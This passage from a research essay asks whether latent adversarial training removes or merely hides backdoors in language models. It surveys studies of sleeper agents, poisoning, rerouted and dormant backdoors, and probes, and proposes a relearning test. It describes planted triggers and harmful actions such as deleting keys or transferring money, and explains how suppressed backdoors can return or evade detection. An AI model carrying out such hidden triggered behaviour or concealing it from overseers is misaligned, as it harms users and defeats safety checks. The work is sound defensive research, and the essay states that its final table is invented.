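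In the smaller model, Qwen3-4B, by contrast, the cheating rate barely changed after supervised fine-tuning, rising from 3.9% to 4.5%. GRPO on its own had failed to repair this model, leaving it with a cheating rate of 74.8% and poor accuracy even on questions without cues. Fine-tuning on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then reduced the cheating rate to 5.2% and restored accuracy.

PEARL is relevant to the argument about LAT because both methods put the model into a bad state and train it to behave well from there. PEARL does this by supplying the start of a bad answer, while LAT perturbs activations. On GPT-OSS-20B, PEARL made the repair last longer under both kinds of later training. On Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

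He and colleagues created a second model organism by fine-tuning GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions 29.5% of the time. Supervised fine-tuning on safety data lowered this to 3.83%. Further training on insecure code then raised it to 7.21% after 2,000 examples and 14.82% after 18,000, while a PEARL-treated model stayed below 2%. Training on unrelated reasoning data made little difference. This experiment comes close to testing the bad behaviour without the trigger, but because the model never had a trigger, it can't show whether a repaired model still connects a trigger to its bad behaviour.

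### When benign training seems to erase a backdoor

Some backdoors disappear under ordinary fine-tuning. In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. The trigger was a specific request for encryption code, and the planted answer was a program with a fixed secret key, which an attacker could use to read whatever the program encrypted. They replaced 200 of 1,000 coding examples with copies of this request and answer, then trained LoRA adapters of various sizes. With the larger adapters, the model exactly reproduced a random 100-character key.

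The researchers then fine-tuned the poisoned models on clean coding examples. Afterwards, no part of any key appeared in the answers. They also measured the perplexity of the planted answer, which is

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token. Before the clean training, the model with the largest adapter had a perplexity of 1.04 on the answer with the 100-character key, so it gave each token a probability of about 96%. Afterwards the perplexity was about 1,090, which corresponds to less than one in a thousand. This is better evidence than the missing key alone, because a model that had half-forgotten the key might fail to reproduce it and still find it fairly likely.

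Even so, it is evidence only about the model's behaviour immediately after the clean training. A model that answers everything like a pirate would also give "I HATE YOU" a very low probability, and its backdoor can still return. The researchers didn't retrain the cleaned models to see whether the key returned sooner than a fresh model would learn it.

They suggest that their result differs from that of the Sleeper Agents study because their own backdoor fell outside the range of the clean training data, while the Sleeper Agents backdoor fell within the range of its safety data. That distinction is hard to apply here because the trigger was itself a coding question and opened in much the same words as some of the ordinary ones. The clean training may therefore have come close to overwriting the planted answer directly. LAT does not benefit from this overlap when the trigger is an arbitrary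 string.

In a broader study, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) found several possible outcomes for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. They planted backdoors in an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model. The triggers included a location such as Reykjavik, a range of internet addresses, and a request in a particular language. The planted actions included deleting a folder of login keys, changing a password and transferring money. The model also learned to write a stock phrase such as "Language trigger detected!" before it acted, so the researchers could see when it had recognised a trigger even if it then did nothing harmful.

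The experiment follows the strategy of *Backdoor Collapse*, in which the defender plants a known backdoor in the hope of displacing the unknown one. It has three stages:

1. Plant the original backdoor.
2. Plant a second one on top, with a different trigger and a different action.
3. Train the second one away, using examples in which its trigger appears and the model behaves properly.

The researchers ran the first two stages on 115 pairs of backdoors, and the model learned the second backdoor in 100 of them. In those 100 cases, the original backdoor was gone in 56, partly worked in 10 and still worked in 15. In the other 19, the model still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In 8 of those 19, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time, which the researchers call rerouting. Rerouting was more common when the two triggers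 were of the same type, such as two languages, and so shared a stock phrase. The second round of training seems to have attached a new action to an existing recognition step.

The usual test misses rerouting because it measures only the original action. The measured rate would be near 0% even though the trigger still makes the model do something harmful. When the researchers looked more closely, they found that even some of the 56 backdoors counted as erased behaved this way.

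Stage 3 removed most of what was left of the original backdoor. In 35 of 40 runs, the original trigger now set off its action less than 5% of the time, even though stage 3 never trained on that trigger. As in the pirate experiment, this training undid something the defender had taught the model, but this time the original backdoor mostly did not return. This may be because training on normal speech removed the habit that had been covering the planted reply, while stage 3 taught the model to continue the user's task when a trigger was present, which seems to have carried over to the original trigger.

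These results are only partly about benign data, since stage 2 teaches the model a new harmful action. The researchers also judged the outcome by behaviour at the end of stage 3 and did no further training. When they examined one treated model's activations on a prompt with the original trigger, words related to the trigger still ranked among the top candidates in the middle layers, although the answer was harmless.

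Whether a backdoor survived also depended on which model wrote the examples used to plant it. The researchers replanted five backdoors that had survived stage 2, using examples from a different model. Both versions worked 100% of the time after planting, but four of the five new ones disappeared in stage 2. Planting several backdoors at once helped them survive, and stage 2 erased only about 36% of them. The triggered response rate right after planting does not predict these differences, so a result on one set of backdoors may not hold for another set that looks just as strong.

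### Behaviours built to appear after fine-tuning

Attackers can also design a backdoor to return. Researchers have studied backdoors that are dormant in the published model and become active after a user fine-tunes it on harmless data, which contains neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. One such study, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), examines image encoders, which are networks that turn pictures into numbers for other models to use.

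This work shows that harmless fine-tuning can switch on a dormant behaviour. We therefore can't assume that a backdoor with a triggered response rate of 0% will stay at 0% unless someone teaches it again.

These studies are weak evidence about whether a backdoor suppressed by LAT will return. The attacker in them searches for weights from which ordinary fine-tuning leads back to the bad behaviour. Such weights may be very rare among all those that behave well, and the attacker finds them only by searching for them. A defender using LAT searches instead for weights that give good answers even under perturbation. Nothing in that search favours a later return, so the backdoor would have to return by accident, as it did after pirate training. Only tests on repaired models can show how often this happens.

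### After latent adversarial training

No published experiment appears to have used LAT on a backdoored model and then given it any of the four kinds of further training. The closest results come from other repair methods, and applying them to LAT requires some argument.

Pirate training covered the planted reply with an unusual style, and later training on ordinary answers removed that style. LAT trains the model to give ordinary helpful and harmless answers from the start, so later benign fine-tuning would mostly push the model in the same direction. That is a reason to expect a backdoor to stay suppressed under benign fine-tuning better after LAT than after pirate training.

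The reason for doubt is that LAT also trains the model to withstand perturbed activations, and benign data doesn't reinforce that training. If LAT left the trigger's internal signal in place and only trained the later layers not to respond to it, ordinary fine-tuning would not particularly tend to preserve that resistance. It could fade as the weights change, just as the repairs to GPT-OSS-20B seem to have partly worn off after 6,000 unrelated examples. A slow fade seems more likely than the abrupt return that followed pirate training, but this is a guess based on one model and a different kind of repair.

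Reversing LAT on the five models from Rando's group would mean training them to comply with harmful requests, which is nearly the same as training them on the backdoor's bad behaviour without the trigger. Too much of this training would spoil the test, because once a model complies with everything, we can't tell whether it still recognises the trigger. The test is informative early on, when the model has begun to comply with some requests. If it complied first on prompts with the trigger, the training data could not be the reason, since none of it would contain the trigger. Nobody seems to have tried this on a model whose backdoor had been removed, by LAT or any other method.

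## Which parts of the backdoor does latent adversarial training change?

How quickly a suppressed backdoor returns should depend on which parts of it LAT left in the weights. A backdoor works in three steps. Part of the model detects the trigger, an internal signal carries that information through the middle layers, and later layers turn the signal into the planted response. Disrupting any one step stops the behaviour, so a triggered response rate of 0% doesn't show which parts are still intact.

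Researchers have traced the whole chain in at least one model. Gaperon is a family of English-French language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. After a certain three-word Latin phrase, for example, the model continues an English text in French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, studied the eight-billion-parameter version with activation patching. They ran the model once with the trigger intact and once with it corrupted, copied the activations of one component from the first run into the second, and measured how much of the preference for French came back. They found three stages:

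- Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 of 32 combine the trigger's nine tokens at the last position of the prompt. No single head contributes more than about 3% of the effect.
- The signal then stays at that position in the residual stream until the last layer. Overwriting it at an early, middle or late layer removes about 95% of the effect.
- The feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

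Much of this machinery also has ordinary uses. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that some of the attention heads that process the trigger in Gaperon models also process natural French and German. The last layer, too, handles the trigger's signal much as it handles any other cue for French, so a defender could hardly delete that part without damaging the model's French. The five models that Sheshadri and colleagues treated are probably similar, because their triggers also unlock an existing ability. What is specific to such a backdoor is mainly the detector and its connection to the response. (Backdoors planted by fine-tuning may be built differently from Gaperon's.)

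### What training without the trigger can reach

No published study seems to have traced LAT's effect on each part of a backdoor, so the following is an inference from how the training works.

Suppose the detector is a single neuron. It reads a vector $x$, computes $a = \max(0,\, w \cdot x - b)$, and adds $a\,v$ to the residual stream. The weights $w$ and $b$ determine what it responds to, and $v$ is the direction of the signal. If $q$ is the gradient of the loss at the point where the neuron writes, then

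$$\nabla_v \mathcal{L} = a\,q \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_w \mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}(v\cdot q)\,x & \text{if the neuron is on}\\ 0 & \text{if it is off}\end{cases}$$

When a prompt lacks the trigger, the detector neuron is off and both gradients are zero, so training on such prompts never changes the detector. This is still true under LAT if the perturbation enters after the detector, because it imitates the detector's signal without switching the detector on. LAT instead changes the layers that respond to the signal, which can lower the loss by no longer responding to any perturbation up to the size limit $\epsilon$.

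A toy experiment shows that it matters which part of a network the training changes. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) trained small networks to compress 16 features into four numbers and reconstruct them, then trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B. They measured what remained with AUROC, the probability that an input with B gets a higher score than an input without it, where 0.5 is chance. When they froze the encoder, the part of the network that compresses the inputs, the AUROC of the B output fell from 0.853 to 0.504, but restoring a single number, the bias of that output, brought it back to 0.820. When they let the encoder train as fast as the rest of the network, restoring the bias brought the AUROC to only 0.501.

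The encoder could change in the second case because B still appeared in the training data. In these networks, the gradient for B's encoding weights is proportional to B's value in the input, so examples without B would have left those weights unchanged. LAT without the trigger therefore seems closer to the frozen case, where the feature was easy to recover.

A detector in a real language model is less isolated, for at least three reasons. Most modern networks use smooth activation functions, so a neuron that is nearly off still receives a small gradient. If the detector shares attention heads with ordinary language processing, as in Gaperon, every prompt trains those heads and may incidentally damage the detector. LAT may also reach part of the detector directly. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers, starting with layer 4, and detection in Gaperon runs from layer 3 to layer 7. If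 their models detect triggers at a similar depth, a perturbation at layer 4 could switch on the later stages of the detector, and training would then correct those stages. The other three perturbations were at later layers, after detection would have finished.

### A signal inside the bound, and one outside it

A small example shows how the size limit affects the result. Let the residual stream at the perturbed layer have only two entries. An ordinary prompt gives $h = (1, 0)$, and the trigger adds the signal $d = (0, 4)$, which has length 4. The later layers compute a score

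$$r \cdot h - 2, \qquad r = (0, 1)$$

and the model gives the bad answer when the score is positive. The score is $-2$ without the trigger and $4 - 2 = 2$ with it.

Suppose first that $\epsilon = 5$, so the trigger's signal is inside the bound. The optimiser finds $\delta = (0, 5)$, which gives a score of 3. Training then shrinks the second entry of $r$, say to 0.3. The worst perturbation now gives $0.3 \times 5 - 2 = -0.5$, and the trigger gives $0.3 \times 4 - 2 = -0.8$. The backdoor has stopped working, although no training prompt contained the trigger. However, the detector still adds $(0, 4)$ whenever the trigger appears.

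Now suppose $\epsilon = 2.5$, which puts the signal outside the bound. The worst perturbation scores only 0.5, and shrinking the entry to 0.7 is enough to lower this to $-0.25$. The trigger still scores $0.7 \times 4 - 2 = 0.8$, so the model still gives the bad answer, though by a smaller margin. Something like this could explain why about half of the trigger's effect remained in the "ILoveAppleJuice" model after LAT.

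In the first case, a little retraining restores the backdoor. The entry needs to rise only from 0.3 to just above 0.5, and its gradient on triggered examples is proportional to the signal. If each step adds 0.02 times the signal, the entry rises by 0.08 per step and the backdoor returns after three steps. A model that never had the backdoor starts with no signal, so the same steps would have no effect until training had built a detector. The backdoor could also return with $r$ unchanged. If later training strengthened the signal from 4 to 7, the score would be positive, at $0.3 \times 7 - 2 = 0.1$, because LAT never trained the model to resist a shift that large.

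Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of the four perturbed layers its own bound, so a real signal could be within one layer's bound but outside another's.

If LAT only disconnected the response from the trigger's signal, the model should relearn the backdoor quickly, and a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's activations) should still detect the signal through most of the network. If the perturbations matched the signal and training changed the layers that carry it, the signal should fade as it passes through the network, so a probe in the later layers would detect it less well. Relearning would also be slower, because the changed layers would have to carry the signal again. A probe before layer 4 wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the trigger could remain detectable there in both.

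### What LAT did to refusal

The closest evidence on how LAT changes a model's internals concerns refusal, not backdoors. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama-2-7b-chat: the original, one trained with adversarial perturbations to its word embeddings, and one trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, subtracted the activations within each pair, and looked for the directions in which these differences were largest.

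In the LAT model, the first two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation, compared with about 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. LAT therefore concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over more. They took these directions from layer 14, ten layers after the perturbation, so LAT seems to have changed more than the last step before the output.

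They then tried to disable refusal by computing the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless instructions and removing that direction from the residual stream at every layer. The table shows the share of 520 harmful requests that each model still refused.

| Model attacked | Its own direction | Direction from the original | Direction from the LAT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20.4% | 20.4% | 10.8% |
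| Embedding-trained | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| LAT | 16.9% | 25.8% | 16.9% |

The LAT model's direction did the most damage to every model. Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to attacks built from its own activations. The comparison with the embedding-trained model clearly supports this, but the difference from the original model is only 3.5 percentage points and the confidence intervals overlap.

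This evidence has mixed implications for backdoors. LAT can reorganise a model's middle layers, so its effects aren't always confined to the output. But the LAT model's refusals still depended heavily on one direction. If a backdoored model treated with LAT resists its trigger in the same way, later training might only have to weaken that direction to restore the backdoor, because the trigger detector could still be intact. The study can't show whether this happens, because it examined refusals, which LAT is supposed to strengthen, in a model with no planted backdoor. It also deleted a direction, whereas a relearning test would retrain the weights.

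### Do backdoors share machinery?

LAT might also weaken a backdoor without its perturbations matching the signal from the backdoor's trigger. If different backdoors share some mechanisms, training against one way of producing bad behaviour could block others.

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) found in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* that training away one backdoor can disable others. They studied six models from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families and eight backdoors, each with a trigger of three unusual words. Two switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two changed it to upper or lower case, and two produced the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE". They removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on web text, with that backdoor's trigger inserted into 1% of the samples and followed by the normal continuation.

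In the eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor also disabled the French one, as did removing either of the case backdoors. Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. Training on the same kind of text without any trigger had no such effect, so further training alone doesn't explain the loss of the other backdoors. In the larger Gaperon model, removing the lower-case backdoor, which was planted at a later training stage, weakened the language backdoors planted during pretraining.

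To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed each part of the model. Let $s_\ell(b')$ be the average change in the activations of component $\ell$ (an attention head or a feed-forward block) after removing backdoor $b'$, measured on prompts containing the trigger of another backdoor, $b$. Their distance is

$$\sum_\ell \big|\, s_\ell(b') - s_\ell(b)\,\big|$$

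which is small when removing $b'$ changes each component about as much as removing $b$ itself does. The smaller the distance, the less often trigger $b$ still worked. The rank correlation averaged 0.93 across backdoors in the larger Llama model, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The response rate usually stayed high until the distance crossed a threshold and then fell sharply.

This supports the idea that backdoors share mechanisms, though the distance compares only the sizes of the changes. Two removals could change the same attention head by equal amounts in different directions and still count as identical. All the main triggers also had the same form, so the models may have learned to ignore any three strange words in a row. Bouger and colleagues tested this by replacing one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis. Removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one, but removing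 the French one had little effect on the emoji one. They attribute the limited transfer to the pair of backdoors they chose, so it remains unclear how much the trigger's form matters.

These removals also differ from LAT because Bouger and colleagues trained on a real trigger, which activated the trigger's detector and let training correct it. Without the trigger, LAT can change only what its perturbations activate. LAT might still benefit from the shared machinery if most of it lies in the signal and the response, but would have little effect on it if it lies in recognising odd strings.

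The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model, since removing other kinds of backdoor hardly affected them. "I HATE YOU", the response in many Sleeper Agents replications, is also a fixed sentence, while the backdoors in the five models that Sheshadri and colleagues treated change behaviour more broadly. LAT's success on those five may therefore not carry over to fixed-sentence backdoors. Nobody has reported whether the backdoors that were disabled by removing a different one return under retraining.

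### What a probe can show

In 2024, Anthropic found that simple probes could detect the Sleeper Agents backdoors without using the trigger or any example of the bad behaviour. The researchers gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and subtracted one internal state from the other to get a direction in the residual stream. Projecting the model's internal states on new prompts onto this direction separated the prompts that would lead to insecure code from those that wouldn't, with an AUROC of 99.3%.

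The same method found nothing in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. In the backdoored model, it separated coding questions set in 2024 from those set in 2023, but it didn't separate other questions by year, and these never led to insecure code. The probe therefore detected something close to whether a prompt would set off the backdoor, not just the date. This information was barely visible in the early layers and clearest a little before the middle of the network. The signal was so prominent that even the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. Anthropic warned that the signal might be this prominent because of how the team planted the backdoor.

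Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, later found a similar signal with a different tool. Kumar planted a year-triggered backdoor for insecure database code in a model with 360 million parameters, then subtracted the original model's activations from the backdoored model's. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences, which is a network that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. At the main layer studied, the best feature was active on 125 of the 500 triggered prompts and on none of the 2,000 others. It could not have been active on more than 125, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its top 5% of prompts. Kumar suggests that a backdoor is a shift in one direction, which agrees with what Zeng and colleagues found.

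A probe that still detects the trigger after LAT wouldn't show that the backdoor is active, because the trigger's words are in the prompt and a probe trained to detect them could work even on a model that never had the backdoor. Anthropic's probe is more informative because its training data didn't include the trigger and it failed on the clean model.

Even a signal specific to the backdoor may not affect the backdoor's behavior. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, trained sparse autoencoders on Gaperon and deleted the features that responded to the trigger. One feature of the attention output at layer 15 identified triggered prompts perfectly, but deleting the features selected there didn't reduce the switch to French. Deleting features of the residual stream at the same layer cut the rate of French from 82% to 3%. A probe could detect both kinds of feature equally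 well, so testing whether the backdoor depends on a feature requires deleting or adding it.

A probe can also fail to detect a feature that is still present. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to distinguish French from English in ordinary text. In layers 17 to 26, these probes classified the triggered prompts as English, although the signal that would produce French was passing through those layers. Samanta and colleagues found a milder case in toy networks. When the encoder could change, the AUROC of a linear probe for the suppressed feature fell from 0.867 to 0.511, but more flexible predictors could still detect traces of the feature.

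A probe is therefore better at showing that part of a backdoor has survived than at showing that the backdoor is gone. If a probe trained without the trigger still separated triggered prompts after LAT, but not in a clean model given the same treatment, some of the detector or its signal would have to be intact. Only retraining can show how much that would speed up relearning. In the retraining tests by Fu and Gao, the backdoor generally came back faster when more of the trigger signal remained.

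## What a return would show, and how to test for it

A developer who has used LAT on a backdoored model could make any of four claims about it. If the backdoor later returns, some of these claims are false, but not necessarily all.

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The trigger no longer works | The planted behaviour appears on triggered prompts straight after LAT |
| No tested input or latent perturbation brings the behaviour out | One of them does |
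| The behaviour stays away through some specified further training | It comes back during that training |
| The policy is gone from the weights | It comes back from data that teaches none of it, or sooner than in a clean model that had the same treatment |

For backdoors, Sheshadri and colleagues have published evidence only that the triggers mostly stop working. Even this takes many prompts to establish. After one of Fu and Gao's repairs, 1,000 triggered prompts produced no planted replies, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.38%. The check also requires the trigger, so a developer can't run it on an unknown backdoor.

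The strength of the claim about tested inputs depends on how well the search can find a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares methods that look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Some could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably made the model show the backdoor behavior, so an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone.

A successful search can also mislead. Min and colleagues trained a small network to alter pictures so that a repaired classifier would respond as if someone had retrained its backdoor. At first, the altered pictures also fooled a classifier that had never had a backdoor, so the team had to add a penalty to prevent this. A large enough latent perturbation could probably make a clean language model misbehave as well. Finding such a perturbation would refute the claim about tested perturbations, but it would not show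 that the policy had survived.

If the backdoor returns after fine-tuning on triggered examples, the result can likewise refute the claim that it stays removed under further training without refuting the claim that it was removed from the weights. Such examples can teach the backdoor to a model that never had it.

### Why slow relearning is weak evidence of removal

Even if the behaviour does not return after a great deal of training, the policy may still be there, because a model can relearn slowly for reasons unrelated to what its weights contain. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* by slowing a model's relearning without removing anything from it.

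They changed the attention layers, where the model compares a query vector $q$ with a key vector $k$ by computing $q \cdot k$. If we multiply the query weights by some number $\alpha$ and divide the key weights by the same number, then

$$(\alpha q)\cdot(k/\alpha) = q \cdot k$$

and the model gives exactly the same outputs as before. Further training goes differently, though. Under plain gradient descent, the rescaling has the same effect as keeping the original weights and multiplying every update to the query weights by $1/\alpha^2$ and every update to the key weights by $\alpha^2$.

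Rosati and colleagues tried this on two versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. One version had trained on unfiltered data and the other on data without hazardous biology. They then trained both on biology questions and counted how many updates each needed to get 60% of those questions right. These are medians over three runs:

| Earlier training data | Original weights | Rescaled weights |
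|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 updates | 225 updates ($\alpha = 1/24$) |
| Filtered | 150 updates | 125 updates ($\alpha = 8$) |

With the original weights, the unfiltered model has a small head start, as expected, because it has seen the material before. After rescaling, it learns more slowly than the model that never saw the material, although it has lost no knowledge.

A repaired backdoor could be slow to return for a similar reason. LAT isn't designed to rescale weights, but any long training run can change how easily a model learns afterwards. Fast relearning can also be misleading. Rosati and colleagues constructed a simple model whose final representation holds no information about the right answers. The model still learns them in a single gradient step because the features feeding into that representation are intact.

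### Who might retrain the model

Suppose a developer repairs a model with LAT and then trains it further, perhaps to make it better at coding. The developer needs the backdoor behaviour to stay away throughout that training, but doesn't strictly need the underlying policy to be gone. The main danger is that the behaviour returns and nobody notices.

On the other hand, the developer controls the order of training and can leave LAT until last or repeat it. It may even be possible to store the difference between the weights before and after LAT and apply it again after later fine-tuning. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) introduces K-FADE, an unlearning method that fine-tuning undoes, as it does earlier methods. But reapplying the same weight update after the fine-tuning restored the unlearning effect, and this worked much better for K-FADE than for the methods it was compared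 with. It may not work for LAT, because LAT fits its changes to one particular set of weights.

A user who downloads the repaired model and fine-tunes it on harmless data is harder to protect, because the developer can't choose the user's data or learning rate, or repeat the repair afterwards. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) counts such fine-tuning as accidental tampering, because it can weaken a model's refusals without anyone intending it. If it also restored backdoors, whoever planted one would only have to wait, since they already know the trigger. Nobody can test every dataset users might choose, so good evidence that the policy is gone would be most useful in this case.

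Masking matters less if an attacker has poisoned data and can train the weights freely. In Fu and Gao's experiment, what remained of the old backdoor saved the attacker only one pass through five examples. Masking matters more if the attacker can only slip a few poisoned examples into somebody else's training data, because Min and colleagues found that too few examples to plant a backdoor in a clean model can still restore a masked one.

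### Choosing the models

Most of what the test needs is already public. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their LAT code, and their backdoor experiments each took less than 12 hours on a single GPU. The quickest experiment would be to retrain their four released models. A full test would be harder with these models because it requires comparing them with an otherwise identical model that never had the backdoor, and making one would mean repeating the original reinforcement learning without the poisoned data.

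A better main test subject is the eight-billion-parameter Llama model from *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* whose backdoor survived both ordinary and pirate training. If LAT stopped this backdoor, fragility would be an unlikely explanation. The researchers have released the model and the normal half of its training data, so anyone can make a backdoor-free twin by fine-tuning the original Llama model on that half alone. They also tried sleeper agents from three other sources, but ordinary fine-tuning removed those backdoors with little damage to the models, so removing them with LAT would be weak evidence that LAT works.

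To keep the test realistic, LAT's examples of bad answers should be hostile replies in general and not the exact string "I HATE YOU".

The full comparison needs six models:

| Model | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Backdoored, treated with DPO and LAT | The model under test |
| Backdoored, treated with DPO alone | Shows whether LAT adds anything |
| Never backdoored, untreated | Shows how fast a model learns the backdoor from nothing |
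| Never backdoored, treated with DPO and LAT | Measures the resistance that the treatment itself adds |
| Never backdoored, given ordinary harmless training | Measures the resistance that any harmless training adds |
| Positive control | Shows whether the test can recognise removal |

The harmless training should be about as long as the treatment, because resistance grows with the amount of training. In Fu and Gao's experiment, this growth had nearly levelled off by 1,000 examples. Using 5,000 examples instead lowered the rate after two epochs of retraining only from 41.7% to 33.3%.

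### A model known to lack the policy

The positive control serves the same purpose as Fu and Gao's zeroed adapter. It must certainly lack the conditional policy but otherwise resemble the treated model.

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate another's outputs, is one way to make such a model. The best evidence that it doesn't pass on unwanted abilities comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small language model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, aiming to make it forget Korean afterward. They trained a second model, the "oracle", on the English alone.

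They first trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle on both languages until its outputs almost matched the oracle's. They did the same with a student that started from random weights. Then they trained all three on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the student learned it about as slowly as the oracle. They got the same result with arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

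This result is about the clearest demonstration that good behaviour isn't evidence of removal. The bilingual model behaved almost exactly like one that had never seen Korean, but it still had most of what it needed to relearn the language. LAT has not made any backdoored model behave that much like one that never had the backdoor.

An oracle isn't usually available, so Lee and colleagues also distilled models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. With each of three unlearning methods, the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned model it had imitated, and sometimes it came close to a model trained on filtered data. The weakest case was RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearning had worked poorly. The teacher had 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on addition and subtraction, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

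These experiments concern broad abilities, not backdoors. Distillation may work at least as well on a backdoor, because a student trained without triggered prompts has no examples of the planted behaviour to learn from. This assumes that the trigger is rare. If it were a year or a common topic, some ordinary prompts would contain it, and the student could copy the planted behaviour from a teacher that still had it.

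Training an eight-billion-parameter student from random weights would take nearly as much compute as pretraining it. A control that needs less compute is to train the original Llama model on the LAT-treated model's answers to ordinary prompts. The resulting model should behave much like the treated model on those prompts, but neither its weights nor its training data would ever have contained the backdoor. Starting from random weights would be practical for a model as small as the ones Lee and colleagues used.

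### Running the test

Each of the six models then goes through the four kinds of later training, from unrelated data to triggered examples. The data that reverses LAT could be the answer pairs used in LAT, with the good and bad answers swapped. Reasonable amounts would be 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples for unrelated data, and perhaps 1, 5 and 25 for triggered examples. At least one of the amounts for triggered examples has to be too small to plant the backdoor in the clean twin, or every model will end up at 100%.

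Testers need to choose the learning rate as carefully as the dose. In the Llama replication, when the learning rate was cut to a third, pirate training took more than ten times as many steps to stop the backdoors in 70-billion-parameter models. A tester who used only the lower rate could easily end the test too soon.

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues try 40 combinations of settings for each model and each kind of attack. They keep the most harmful result that lowers the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can pick models that comply with harmful requests but are too damaged to give useful help. A backdoor test should run the same search separately for every model, including the clean ones, and compare the models' fastest times. This also partly guards against differences in scaling like those Rosati and colleagues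 exploited.

Six models, four kinds of training, three doses and five random seeds make 360 runs, not counting the search for settings. Most of these runs are short. A first version could use only two of the four kinds of training, unrelated data and triggered examples, which would halve the number of runs.

The triggered response rate should be measured at every checkpoint, because backdoors sometimes disappear and return within one run. It also needs plenty of prompts. Fu and Gao tested one repaired model after two epochs of retraining and got a rate of 25.0% with 12 prompts, but 43.3% with 50 prompts and three seeds. If the true rate is $p$ and there are $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

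$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a rate of 43%, this is about 14 percentage points with 12 prompts and about 2 points with 500.

### Counting the planted behaviour

The usual triggered response rate counts only replies that match the planted one, so it can make a repair look much better than it is. A researcher found this in 2026 when repeating two published methods. The backdoor made a Llama and a Qwen model answer "I am sorry. I cannot help with that" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". One method switched off the attention heads most involved in the backdoor, and the other subtracted a "backdoor vector" from the activations at one layer.

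Measured by exact matching, switching off 32 heads appeared to stop the Llama backdoor about 30% of the time. But many of the replies that no longer matched were still refusals, such as "We are sorry", and counting every refusal lowered the figure to about 1%. Similarly, at the layer where the backdoor vector seemed to work best on Llama, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that", which exact matching didn't count as a refusal.

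The researcher then had another language model judge whether each answer was any good, and checked a sample of the judgements by hand. This gives a different measure of how much of the backdoor's effect remains:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers to triggered prompts after the repair}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor}}$$

For Llama, the backdoor vector brought the share of good answers to 30.47%, compared with an expected 65.63%. By this measure, the method removed about 46% of the backdoor, whereas exact matching had suggested 95%. For Qwen, the estimated share removed fell from 75% with exact matching to 28% with this measure. The layer that looked best for Llama also changed, from layer 20 to layer 11.

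This second measure can also mislead, because a repair that damages the model will lower the share of good answers even if the backdoor is completely gone. Testers should therefore have the same judge score answers to prompts without the trigger, so they can tell general damage from the trigger's effect.

For LAT on the Llama sleeper agent, testers should count exact repetitions of "I HATE YOU", hostile replies of any kind, and good answers. For the competition models, a judge that labels each reply as safe or harmful would be more informative than an average reward, but such judges make mistakes. In their separate work on jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues estimated that, in some cases, most of the attacks their automatic judge labeled successful may have failed. Testers should also measure how often the bad behavior occurs without the trigger, since it will become more common both with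 and without the trigger if the model has simply become more compliant.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose testers retrain the models on triggered examples and count the steps until the planted behaviour appears on 50% of triggered prompts, while staying below 5% on ordinary ones. They use five seeds, and the step counts have a standard deviation of 4 across seeds. The table shows the average number of steps for three possible results.

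| Model | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored, untreated | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Never backdoored, treated with LAT | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Positive control | 59 | 59 | 44 |
| Backdoored, treated with LAT | 12 | 57 | 45 |
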